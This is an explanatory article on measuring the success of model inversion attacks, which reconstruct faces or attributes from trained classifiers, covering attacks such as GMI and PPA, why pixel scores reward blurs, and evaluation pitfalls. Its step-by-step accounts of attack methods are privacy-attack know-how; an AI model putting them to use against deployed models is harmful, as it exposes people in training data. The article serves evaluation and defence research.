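# How to measure the success of model inversion attacks when one class label fits many inputs

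## Model inversion, and why one label fits many images

A model inversion attack is a privacy attack that tries to work back from a trained machine-learning model to its training data. The attacker does not have those data, but has the model or can at least send it queries. In the standard example, the model is a face recogniser that tells several hundred people apart, and the attacker uses it to produce a picture of one of them. The first such attack, in 2014, inferred patients' genetic markers from a linear model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the subject from that attack onward, covering more than 130 papers on images, text and graphs.

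It is not obvious how to tell whether a model inversion attack has worked, because a reconstructed face has no single original to compare it with. The data owner may hold two hundred different photographs of the person, and an attacker could produce a good likeness that matches none of them. How severe these attacks look therefore depends a great deal on what the evaluator counts as a success.

### What a classifier returns

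A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image x, a network with C classes computes C raw numbers o_1, …, o_C, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

P_T(y|x) = exp(o_y) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

Here T is the target model, the classifier under attack, and y is a class label. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the model returns the label with the highest score. Reading 0.936 as the probability that the image shows y is reasonable, at best, only for images like those in the training data. The formula can give a score near 1 even for an image that shows nobody.

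*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced an attack that uses the confidence scores face recognition services commonly returned along with the name. The attack starts from a blank image, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the chosen person's score, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. Against small networks trained to recognise 40 people, it produced greyscale faces, often blurred, that people could match to the right person far more often than by guessing.

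The same search fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three deep face recognisers in *The Secret Revealer*, and it produced meaningless patterns. The target model gave every pattern the intended label, but a separate classifier recognised the intended person in none of them. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and hardly any such list looks like a face, so a search with no other guidance can stop at an enormous number of wrong images.

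### Searching through a generator

Zhang and colleagues responded by restricting the search to images that look like faces, and nearly every later attack on image classifiers does the same. The attacker uses a generator, a network G that turns a vector of numbers w into a realistic image G(w). The attacker trains it on auxiliary data, which are public images of the same general kind as the private ones but usually of different people. The generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The attacker then searches over w instead of searching over pixels directly.

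Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, give a version (PPA for short) whose steps are easy to follow:

1. Take a generator. PPA uses StyleGAN2, which anyone can download already trained on FFHQ, a public set of 70,000 face photographs. One generator serves for attacks on many target models.
2. Draw 2,000 random vectors, turn each into an image, and put the image and its mirror image through the target model. Keep the 200 vectors with the highest average score for the target class.
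3. Improve each of the 200 by gradient descent, that is, by small repeated changes to w that raise the target score. A random crop at every step makes it harder for an image to score well through one lucky arrangement of pixels.
4. Crop and resize each finished image in 100 random ways, average the target model's scores over all of them, and keep the 50 images with the highest averages.

Step four exists because nearly all the finished images, including the bad ones, score close to 1.0. Struppek and colleagues show three reconstructions that scored near 1.0 but look little like the target person. When these images were randomly cropped, their average scores fell almost to zero.

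In general form, as Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write it, the attacker looks for

w* = argmin over w of [ −log P_T(y|G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

The label y is the target class, whose inputs the attacker wants to recover, and G(w*) is the reconstruction. The identity loss, −log P_T(y|G(w)), is 0 when the target model gives the image a score of 1, about 0.7 at a score of 0.5, and 4.6 at a score of 0.01. The prior term L_prior(w) penalises images that look unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In GMI, the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, the prior term comes from the discriminator's output for the image, and the loss weights are equivalent to λ = 0.01.

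PPA has no prior term. It relies on the generator alone for realism, because a discriminator would pull the results towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. PPA also replaces the logarithmic identity loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the target logit is P_T − 1, so at a score of 0.99 the gradient is only a hundredth of its maximum size, and a search that began from a poor face tends to stay with it. Struppek and colleagues instead use a distance from hyperbolic geometry, which still gives a usable gradient at high scores.

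The best-known attacks differ mostly in how they train the generator and which part of it they search. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) collects most of them in one toolbox. The latest attack in the table below, IF-GMI, comes from *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024).

| Attack | Published | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson et al. | 2015 | Searches the pixels directly, with no generator |
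| GMI | 2020 | Searches the input vectors of a generator trained on public images |
| KEDMI | 2021 | Uses the target model's scores on public images to train the generator, and fits a distribution of input vectors to each class |
| PPA | 2022 | Uses a ready-made StyleGAN2, with selection before and after the search |
| PLG-MI | 2023 | Labels public images with the target model, and trains a generator that takes the label as an input |
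| LOMMA | 2023 | Adds a different loss, and extra models distilled from the target model, to an existing attack |
| IF-GMI | 2024 | Searches the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input |

### How much of the model the attacker sees

In their usual form, all seven assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. An attacker would have this access if the model were leaked or available to download.

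In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the vector of scores the model returns. An attack that uses gradients must then estimate them by trial and error, which is slow over raw pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about two queries per pixel for each gradient, at 70 milliseconds per query. At that rate, a single step on their 10,304-pixel images would take about 24 minutes, and they estimated that a whole attack on either of their two larger networks would take 50 to 80 days. Later black-box attacks search the much shorter input vector of a generator, and use genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning instead of gradients.

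In the most restricted case, the model returns only a label. Many papers also call this black-box, so a reader can't tell from the term whether the attacker saw more than the label. An attacker can still search using labels alone. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker makes small changes to an image, observes which ones change the label, and uses the results to estimate which direction to move in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, avoid this search. They use the target model to label a large public image set, train an image generator with those labels, and then generate images of the target class.

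### One label, many images

A face recogniser's label records who is in the picture but not the pose, lighting, expression, age or background, and a good recogniser gives the same label when these change. The classifier is therefore a many-to-one mapping, as *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) puts it, and inverting it gives a distribution over images, p(x|y), rather than a single image. The paper's attack, KEDMI, learns a mean and a spread of input vectors for each person, from which the attacker can generate any number of faces.

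Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, make p(x|y) the explicit goal, which they note is a shift away from recovering the exact training images. The form of the objective follows from Bayes' rule, by which p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) · p(x). After taking negative logarithms, the identity loss corresponds to p(y|x) and the prior term to p(x). The attacker knows neither factor exactly, and substitutes the target model's scores for p(y|x) and the generator's distribution of faces for p(x). If the scores are overconfident or the public faces are unlike the private ones, the result shifts accordingly. With zero weight on the prior, the method of Wang and colleagues converges to the single image that scores best; as the weight grows without limit, it returns ordinary public faces regardless of the target class.

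In the two usual private datasets, each label covers many photographs. FaceScrub has 106,863 photographs of 530 celebrities, about 200 each. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, of whom researchers usually take 1,000 as the private set, with about 30 photographs each. They usually train the generator on FFHQ or on the remaining CelebA identities. An FFHQ generator produces the whole head and a background, while the FaceScrub and CelebA images in these experiments are close crops of the face. Struppek and colleagues conclude that such a generator probably cannot produce a private photograph, or even something close to one, from any input vector. They do not count this as a failure of the attack, because a picture in a very different style can still show a person's identity. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) similarly describes the aim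 as images "semantically similar to the class identities". A pixel-by-pixel score against one chosen photograph is therefore a poor measure of success.

Some attacks called model inversion do have one right answer. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the term for inversion from outputs, gradients and embeddings, with single samples, classes or whole distributions as possible targets. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a particular input. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), the attacker trains a decoder to turn an embedding back into the DNA sequence behind it, and the training loss compares each output with the original sequence. Gradient attacks also try to recover particular examples, the ones from which a training step computed its gradient. They need access during training, as *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) points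 out, so they don't work for someone who has only the finished model. The natural test for both kinds of attack is to compare the result directly with the original. Liu and colleagues use the name "data reconstruction" for recovering one input from its score vector, and "training class inference" for producing representative samples of a label. Measures designed for data reconstruction need a separate justification before they are used for training class inference.

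### Three sets of images that are easy to confuse

For any target class y there are three sets of images to keep apart.

- The accepted images are those to which the target model gives the label y.
- The recognisable images are those that a person who knows y would say show y. Ho and colleagues write this judgement as an idealised classifier, the "oracle".
- The private images are the photographs of y in the training data.

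Almost all the private images belong to both of the other sets, except for mislabelled photographs and the few that the model misclassifies. The accepted and recognisable sets match each other much less closely. A photograph of y in deep shadow may be recognisable but still get another label, while the meaningless patterns from the pixel search and PPA's three misleading faces are accepted without being recognisable. One reason is that a classifier only has to learn what separates y from the other people on its list. If a combination of beard and glasses is enough, it may not use the shape of the nose.

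The objective rewards images that the model accepts and, through the prior, images that look realistic. It doesn't measure likeness, so the attacker has to hope that likeness improves as the score rises. Whether it does depends on the model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the target score at each step of an attack, along with the distance, in a feature space, to the nearest private image of the class. Against an ordinary model, the score rose gradually while the distance shrank. Against a defended model, the score came close to its maximum early and the distance hardly moved, so the search ended on a face that the model accepted but that was still far from any private image of that person.

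Most mistakes in evaluating these attacks come from confusing three sets of images: those the target model accepts as the person, those recognisable as the person, and the private training images. An evaluator who uses the target model's own score as proof of success treats accepted images as recognisable. The usual remedy, a second classifier trained on the same private data, is a better check, but it may accept some of the same wrong images. An evaluator who marks down a reconstruction because it differs from a certain photograph is requiring a private image, even though a recognisable one would already expose the person. A striking likeness also does not show that the attacker has recovered a training photograph, since a recognisable image need not be one of the private images. The attacker can check only whether the target model accepts an image, because they have no private images to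 compare it with and often do not know what the person looks like.

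## Why comparison with a single original fails

An evaluator, unlike the attacker, has the private photographs. The simplest test measures how far the reconstruction is from one of them, using scores from research on image compression and restoration. Many privacy papers still do this. *FedPix* (2026), in which participants in joint training share compressed or synthetic versions of their data, counts greater similarity between a reconstruction and the original as greater leakage. But when one label covers many photographs, such scores can rank a featureless blur above a perfect likeness.

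### Squared error, PSNR and SSIM

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between two images at corresponding pixels. For images a and b with N pixel values each,

MSE(a, b) = (1/N) Σ_i (a_i − b_i)²

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a guess that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has an MSE of 0.01.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, on which higher means closer:

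PSNR(a, b) = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE(a, b))

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. When MAX is 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Doubling the MSE always lowers the PSNR by 10 · log10(2), or about 3 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μ_a μ_b + C1)(2σ_ab + C2)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + C1)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C2)]

Here μ is the average brightness of an image, σ² its variance, and σ_ab the covariance of the two images. C1 and C2 are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0-to-1 scale, that keep the denominator away from zero. Software normally computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1, images with no pattern in common score near 0, and an image compared with its negative scores below 0.

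All three scores compare what is at the same position in both images. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel lines up with a white one, so the shifted copy has an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 0 dB. A plain grey image has an MSE of only 0.25 and a PSNR of 6 dB. SSIM, computed over the whole pattern, is about −1 for the shifted copy and 0 for the grey image. Hair, eyelids and the edge of a jaw also become misaligned when a head turns slightly.

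### Why a blur scores better than a perfect attack

Suppose the evaluator picks a photograph X at random from the private images of the class. Let m be the average of those images, pixel by pixel, and let V = E‖X − m‖² be their total variance, which is the average squared distance between a photograph and m. The attacker outputs an image g without knowing which photograph the evaluator will pick. Then

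E‖X − g‖² = V + ‖g − m‖²

because the cross term, 2(X − m)·(m − g), averages to zero. The error is smallest when g = m, and is then V. For a face seen in many poses and lights, m is a blur.

Now suppose that the attack is perfect, and produces a new, sharp photograph X′ of the right person, drawn from the same distribution as the private ones. The average of ‖X′ − m‖² is then also V, so

E‖X − X′‖² = V + V = 2V

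The perfect attack has twice the squared error of the blur, so its PSNR is 3 dB lower when computed from the average error. Averaging PSNR over separate pairs gives a somewhat different gap. Even an attacker who stole the training photographs and output one at random would have an expected error of 2V, because the evaluator would usually have picked a different one.

For example, suppose each photograph in a class is a single pixel, dark (0.2) in half of them and bright (0.8) in the other half. A guess of 0.5 matches no photograph, but it is always off by 0.3, so its MSE is 0.09 and its PSNR is 10.5 dB. A fresh sample from the class is exactly right half the time and off by 0.6 the other half, so it scores worse, with an average MSE of 0.18 and a PSNR of 7.4 dB.

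*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved a more general version for image restoration, where an algorithm must recover a picture from a damaged copy that does not fully determine it. Averaging all the pictures that could have produced the copy, weighted by their probability, gives the lowest squared error. The average tends to be blurry, because an average of valid images need not be a valid image. Drawing one of these pictures at random, with the same probabilities, gives perfectly realistic output but exactly twice the error. A class label can be treated as an extremely damaged copy that preserves only the identity.

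SSIM has the same problem. Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for any measure of distance from an original, requiring a smaller average distance never improves the best achievable realism and may reduce it. In their experiments, the conflict was milder for measures that respond to the content of an image. A better pairwise measure therefore helps, but a separate test of realism is still needed.

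### Comparing with the nearest private image

The usual fix is to compare each reconstruction with the closest private image of the class. Fang and colleagues list this as the KNN distance, for "k nearest neighbours", with k usually set to 1. Evaluators now mostly compute it from a neural network's features instead of from pixels, as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) does with the face recogniser FaceNet. With this measure, an attacker who recovers a training photograph exactly correctly gets a distance of zero.

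Whether measuring distance to the nearest of several references also removes the blurred image's advantage depends on how the class is spread out. In the one-pixel class it does, because a fresh sample always matches a reference exactly, while the grey guess is still off by 0.3. But suppose that photographs vary in many independent ways, each following a bell curve. The squared distance from a fresh sample to any one reference is then distributed like twice the squared distance from the average image to that reference. Even with the smallest of twenty such distances, the average image still scores as closer than the fresh sample.

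The result also depends on the number of references, since adding photographs can only shorten the distance to the nearest one. Suppose a face unrelated to the target has a 5% chance of falling within the matching distance of any single photograph, independently of the others. Then 5% of unrelated faces count as matches with one reference, 79% with 30 (a typical number for a person in CelebA), and practically all with 200 (as in FaceScrub). Nearest-image scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable unless the evaluator uses the same number of references for each.

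*SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten reconstruction attacks, trained the same type of network on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people, or one to twenty photographs each, and compared every reconstruction with the nearest training photograph of the same person. For the GMI attack, which *SoK* calls Revealer, average SSIM rose from 0.101 with one photograph per person to 0.162 with twenty, and MSE fell from 0.123 to 0.088. By these measures, the larger training set leaked more. But *SoK* also used GPT-4o, a multimodal model, to judge which of six reconstructions, one per training-set size, looked most like each of 1,000 particular photographs. GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the smallest set for 349 photographs and the one from the largest for 54. The extra reference photographs may not explain the whole rise in the scores, because training on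 more data also changes the target model.

The average nearest-image distance also doesn't account for repetition. If an attack recovers one of a person's twenty photographs and outputs it twenty times, the average distance is zero even though the other nineteen photographs remain private. Wen and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of private images that are the nearest match to at least one reconstruction.

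### DeepDream against a face generator

The same benchmark contains a clear case in which ranking attacks by pixel scores favours the wrong one. DeepDream, originally a way of visualising what a network has learned, searches the pixels directly for an image with a high target score. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and the overall size of the pixel values. Revealer searches the inputs of a generator trained on faces. Wen and colleagues ran both against VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. The table includes the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of private images.

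| Measure | DeepDream | Revealer |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.346 | 0.162 |
| MSE (lower is closer) | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 14.0 dB | 10.7 dB |
| FID (lower is closer) | 370 | 93 |
| Private images matched, by SSIM | 6.8% | 38.3% |
| Private images matched, by MSE | 7.6% | 32.2% |

DeepDream has the best result on all three pixel scores, and its squared error is less than half of Revealer's. But when Wen and colleagues inspected the images, they judged the three generator-based attacks, including Revealer, to be the best on CelebA, which agrees with FID. DeepDream's reconstructions also cluster around only 6.8% of the photographs. With twenty photographs per person, that is between one and two each, compared with nearly eight for Revealer.

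DeepDream's penalties, which favour smooth images, probably explain most of its lead. Fredrikson's original pixel search, which has no such penalties, scored an SSIM of 0.023 and an MSE of 0.126 on the same model. DeepDream's MSE is only a third of that, but its FID is worse, at 370 against 337. Revealer's error is 2.1 times DeepDream's, close to the factor of two in the derivation. That may be a coincidence, since DeepDream does not output the exact class average and Revealer is far from perfect. The ranking of the two attacks also depends on the size of the training set. Revealer was slightly ahead on both SSIM and MSE with one photograph per person, but behind with two.

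FID can be a worse guide than pixel scores. Inv-Alignment, an attack that trains a decoder to turn a classifier's scores back into images, produced recognisable human faces on CelebA. DeepInversion, which searches over pixels, produced some images with little visible content. Yet DeepInversion had the better FID (235 against 358), while Inv-Alignment had the better SSIM, PSNR and MSE. Pixel scores agreed better with FID when Wen and colleagues looked only at generator-based attacks, with the correlation between PSNR and FID rising from 0.117 to 0.721. These attacks all produce fairly sharp faces, so blur doesn't improve any of their pixel scores much. Pixel scores are most misleading when the attacks being compared differ in how smooth their images are.

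### Pixel scores when there is an original

Pixel scores can also fail for attacks that do have a single right answer. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues tested this in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), using gradient inversion, which recovers an image from the parameter changes that a model computed from it. They attacked 14 classifiers on each of five datasets, which covered objects, faces and dog breeds. Five people judged every reconstruction. For objects, they chose a class from up to 20 candidates or answered "none". For faces and dogs, they saw an original beside a reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed, with some mismatched pairs mixed in to catch bias. A majority vote decided whether each reconstruction was recognisable.

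Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how many reconstructions people recognised and by each automatic score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of classifier pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.47 means the rankings agree on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

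| Dataset | MSE | PSNR | SSIM | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The pixel scores carry some information, but a developer who used them to choose the more private of two classifiers would often choose wrongly. On CIFAR-100, SSIM ranked about 35% of classifier pairs in the opposite order to people. MSE and PSNR also rank some classifiers differently from each other, although for any single pair of images one is a function of the other. One reason is that PSNR uses the logarithm of the error, and averaging logarithms can produce a different ranking from averaging errors.

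The last column is a measure that Sun and colleagues trained on the human answers. SemSim is a network f that turns an image into a list of features, and the score is the distance between the features of the original and those of the reconstruction. Each training example consists of an original x, a reconstruction x⁺ that people recognised, and one, x⁻, that they did not. The loss is

max{ d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α, 0 }

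where d is the distance between features and α is 1. If the recognisable image is at distance 0.6 and the unrecognisable one at 1.2, the loss is 0.4, and it reaches zero only when the second distance exceeds the first by 1. For each row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained SemSim on the other four datasets, so its higher agreement is not the result of having seen the test images. It also held up on three gradient attacks absent from its training, with τ between 0.73 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100.

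*Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) uses SemSim as its preferred measure of how well altered video hides factory workers. Sun and colleagues warn that SemSim may do worse on very different material, such as medical images. It has two further problems for model inversion. It needs an original, so an evaluator with two hundred photographs of a person must still decide which one to use. It was also trained to separate recognisable reconstructions from unrecognisable ones, but a face generator often fails by producing a clear picture of someone else. Sun and colleagues did not test that kind of failure in their experiments.

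Squared error causes related problems when an attacker trains with it. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied decoders that, like Inv-Alignment, reconstruct an individual input from its score vector. An earlier decoder of this kind produced faces of good visual quality, but a classifier assigned fewer than 2% of them to the right person. Zhou and colleagues think this happens because the details that separate one class from another contribute little to the squared error, so training concentrates on the rest of the image. People could often still see the resemblance, so the classifier's low figure may understate what the images revealed.

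### Where a pairwise score is the right test

The evaluator should compare a reconstruction with a single original only when the attacker's information came from one particular image. A gradient computed from a single photograph, an embedding and a score vector all come from one image, but a class label does not. When there is one source image, the comparison is needed because a picture of the right person in another pose has not recovered the input.

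- In gradient inversion, pixel scores against the original are standard. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports MSE, PSNR and SSIM for the images it recovers from a navigating agent, and adds the share of the agent's actions that the attacker inferred correctly.
- Embedding inversion also has an original, though the embedding may have discarded much of it. *DRAG* (2025), which reconstructs images from a network's internal representations, prefers a multi-scale form of SSIM and two comparisons of network features to MSE and PSNR, on the ground that they match human judgement better.
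- A face template is an embedding that a recognition system stores to identify someone. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, compared each reconstruction with the true photograph through a separate face recogniser, and counted a success when the similarity passed a calibrated threshold. Between 67% and 100% of reconstructions from face-recognition embeddings passed, depending on the attack, against a few per cent at most for general-purpose image encoders. The comparison is still with one original, but it tests identity and leaves pose and lighting aside.
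- Recovery of a named training image is the remaining case. Wen and colleagues mention an attack in which the attacker knows the whole training set except for one image and tries to reconstruct the missing one.

Even in these cases, a pixel score can mislead if most of the image is irrelevant. Suppose 90% of a picture is black background, which the reconstruction matches exactly, and the MSE over the remaining pixels is 0.5. The MSE for the whole picture is then 0.05, which gives a PSNR of 13 dB, while the PSNR for the remaining pixels is 3 dB. *LightSplit* (2026), a defence for models split between two parties, adds scores for the foreground alone when images are mostly black. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, recommends reporting image similarity as an improvement over what the attacker could have guessed beforehand, together with a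 re-identification test.

For images with class labels, the class average is a natural baseline of that kind, since no guess made without information about the particular image can have an expected squared error below V. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, used this baseline to check a method in which a data owner sends an auditor a few numbers about each training image. They trained a decoder to turn those numbers back into images, and its output was no closer to the originals than the class average was. This is good evidence that the decoder recovered little individual detail, but it does not rule out leakage. An attack could draw its guess at random from the images still possible given the attacker's information, weighted by their probability. By Blau and Michaeli's result, its expected squared error would be twice the variance remaining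 among those images. Such an attack must therefore eliminate more than half of V before its squared error drops below that of the class average. Li and colleagues also ran a re-identification test, which identified fewer than a quarter as many images from the numbers as from the model's final features.

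## Deciding what the attack must reveal, and with which controls

Pixel scores and re-identification tests measure different things, and the choice between them depends on what the attacker is supposed to have learned. "The model leaks its training data" can mean that the attacker now knows what somebody looks like, has recovered a particular photograph, or can tell whether a patient carries a certain gene. An attack may achieve one of these without the others. The evaluator should therefore write down the claim, pick a measure that would be low if the claim were false, and then check how well the attacker would have done without the model.

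### Likeness, photograph or attribute

Class-level leakage reveals what the members of a class have in common, such as one person's facial features. Sample-level leakage reveals what is particular to one training image, such as an expression or the room in the background. In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that the harm from class-level leakage depends on what the labels stand for. In a face recogniser each label is a person, so a typical image of the class identifies somebody. In a model that diagnoses diseases from X-rays each label is a disease, and a typical image may show only what is already in textbooks. An attack on the diagnostic model threatens a patient's privacy when it reproduces that patient's own scan. Sample-level leakage matters for faces too, because a varied set of reconstructions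 can expose someone's hairstyles and accessories. Li and colleagues propose a score for sample-level leakage, DDCS, that rates how close an attack comes to each private image.

In attribute inference, the attacker already has most of a person's record and wants one missing value. The 2014 attack on the warfarin model did this. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attribute inference from "typical instance reconstruction", its term for attacks that produce a representative face. Unlike a representative face, an inferred attribute is right or wrong for each individual.

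| Claim | What counts as success | Measures that fit | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows what the person looks like | The image shows the right person, in any pose | A second classifier, human or multimodal judges, distance in a face recogniser's features | Faces from the generator alone |
| The attacker has recovered a training photograph | The image matches that photograph better than it matches unseen photographs of the same person | Distance to the private images, together with coverage | The nearest image the attacker already had |
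| The attacker knows a missing attribute | The value is correct for that individual | Matthews correlation, G-mean, precision among the most confident guesses | The commonest value, or a prediction from the other attributes |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of attribute inference. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients carry a gene. Answering "no" for everybody is right 80% of the time. An attack that finds 100 of the carriers and wrongly flags 100 other patients is also right 80% of the time, although it has clearly learned something. Mehnaz and colleagues recommend two further measures, computed from the numbers of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

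G-mean = √[ TP/(TP + FN) · TN/(TN + FP) ]

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. The blanket "no" scores 0 on both G-mean and MCC, while the attack scores 0.66 and 0.375 respectively. Random guessing can reach a G-mean of 0.5 but an MCC of only 0. The widely used F1 score has the opposite weakness to accuracy, because answering "yes" to everybody still scores 0.33 in this example.

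Other claims need their own measures. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for military image classifiers, where the list of things a model can recognise may itself be sensitive. The test averages four scores into one risk figure: how often a second classifier recognises the reconstructions, how well a multimodal model can work out the class names (two separate scores), and how much the reconstructions help someone train a copy of the target model. Of the three networks compared, VGG16 had the highest average risk, although the second classifier recognised its reconstructions least often. Someone who saw only the average could easily conclude that VGG16's reconstructions were the most recognisable.

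### Whether a class average is a breach

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) made the best-known objection to treating model inversion as a privacy breach. They argued that inversion, unlike membership inference, can't reveal whether a given record was in the training set, because it works in exactly the same way whether or not the model trained on that record. It produces an average of the features that characterise a class, not a specific training image. For the warfarin model, this would be an average of different patients' genomes. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the objection but allows one exception, a badly overfitted model for which the training sample makes up the whole class.

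The objection is right about individual photographs, and papers that call every likeness "reconstructed training data" overstate their results. "Average" describes recent attacks less accurately, since KEDMI and PPA produce sharp and varied faces, but the features those faces share are still properties of the class.

There can still be a breach. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) argue in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that aggregate information about a label can itself be sensitive, and they give face recognition as an example. Deleting one of a person's 200 photographs would hardly change what an attacker can reconstruct, but deleting all 200 would remove the label and leave the attacker without a target. The likeness therefore comes from the training data, though not from any single photograph. When the label is a disease that thousands of patients share, deleting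 everything about one patient changes the class very little, so the objection holds.

The same distinction affects formal privacy guarantees. Differential privacy, the standard guarantee, adds noise during training so that including or excluding any single record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If each record is one photograph, the guarantee applies to each photograph rather than to the face it shows. For all 200 photographs of one person, it weakens from ε to 200ε.

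A model can also expose people who were never in its training set. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that most attribute inference attacks exploit population correlations that the model reveals, and work equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Following the computer scientist Graham Cormode, they count this as a privacy risk whenever it improves guesses about individuals, but distinguish it from the risk a person takes on by contributing data, which a developer might be able to prevent.

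Class-level leakage may be hard to prevent in an accurate model. Mehnaz and colleagues call vulnerability to typical instance reconstruction a feature of good classifiers, because an attacker can recover the essence of each class from a model that has learned it. How much leakage counts as a breach is therefore partly a policy question, as Balle and colleagues say of reconstruction in general. They suggest setting the threshold at the least leakage that would seriously harm the person. For example, an attack that reveals a car's licence plate can harm the owner even if it gets the background wrong.

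### A formal definition, and rules for selecting outputs

When the claim is that an attack reconstructs a training set, the evaluator can use the definition in *SoK*, the benchmark of ten attacks. The attacker has a target model m and some extra knowledge k. The extra knowledge specifies whether the private data stayed fixed during training, whether access is white-box or black-box, and whether the attacker has no data, data from a similar distribution, or data from the same distribution. A reconstruction algorithm A turns m and k into a set of images

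D_rec = A^k(m), with |D_rec| = |D_tar|

where D_tar is the private set and the bars count images. The sizes must match because an attacker with unlimited output could list every possible image. That list would contain the whole training set and reveal nothing about it.

The evaluator also chooses a measure μ of the difference between the two sets. The attack achieves exact reconstruction under μ if μ(D_rec, D_tar) = 0, and approximate reconstruction if μ(D_rec, D_tar) ≤ ε, for a tolerance ε that the evaluator sets. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.)

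The meaning of exact reconstruction depends on the measure used, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. FID compares the means and covariances of image features, so two sets with no image in common can in principle have an FID of zero. The benchmark also pairs the average nearest-image distance with coverage. No attack can meet the definition with this pair, because it requires both numbers to be zero, and coverage is best at 1 and can never be 0. Replacing coverage with the uncovered share (one minus coverage) solves the problem.

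An attacker may generate more images than the private set contains and discard some, provided that the selection uses no information about the private images. PPA's final step follows this rule because it ranks images by the target model's scores on random crops. An evaluator breaks the rule by keeping the outputs closest to the private photographs, or those that score highest on a classifier trained on private data.

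Breaking the rule can greatly inflate an attack's measured success. Suppose each output has an independent 2% chance of resembling the target. If the evaluator looks at 100 outputs per person and reports only the best one, the attack appears to succeed for 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, of the people. An attacker with the same 100 images would have about two good ones but no way to identify them.

This kind of selection is easy to find in published work. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare reconstructions from different training-set sizes, but first kept only the 1,000 from each size with the highest PSNR relative to the target photographs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer, compares defences in a figure showing the reconstructions to which a classifier trained on private data assigned the highest confidence. Both choices may suit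 a comparison between models, but the selected images are better than what an attacker would typically have.

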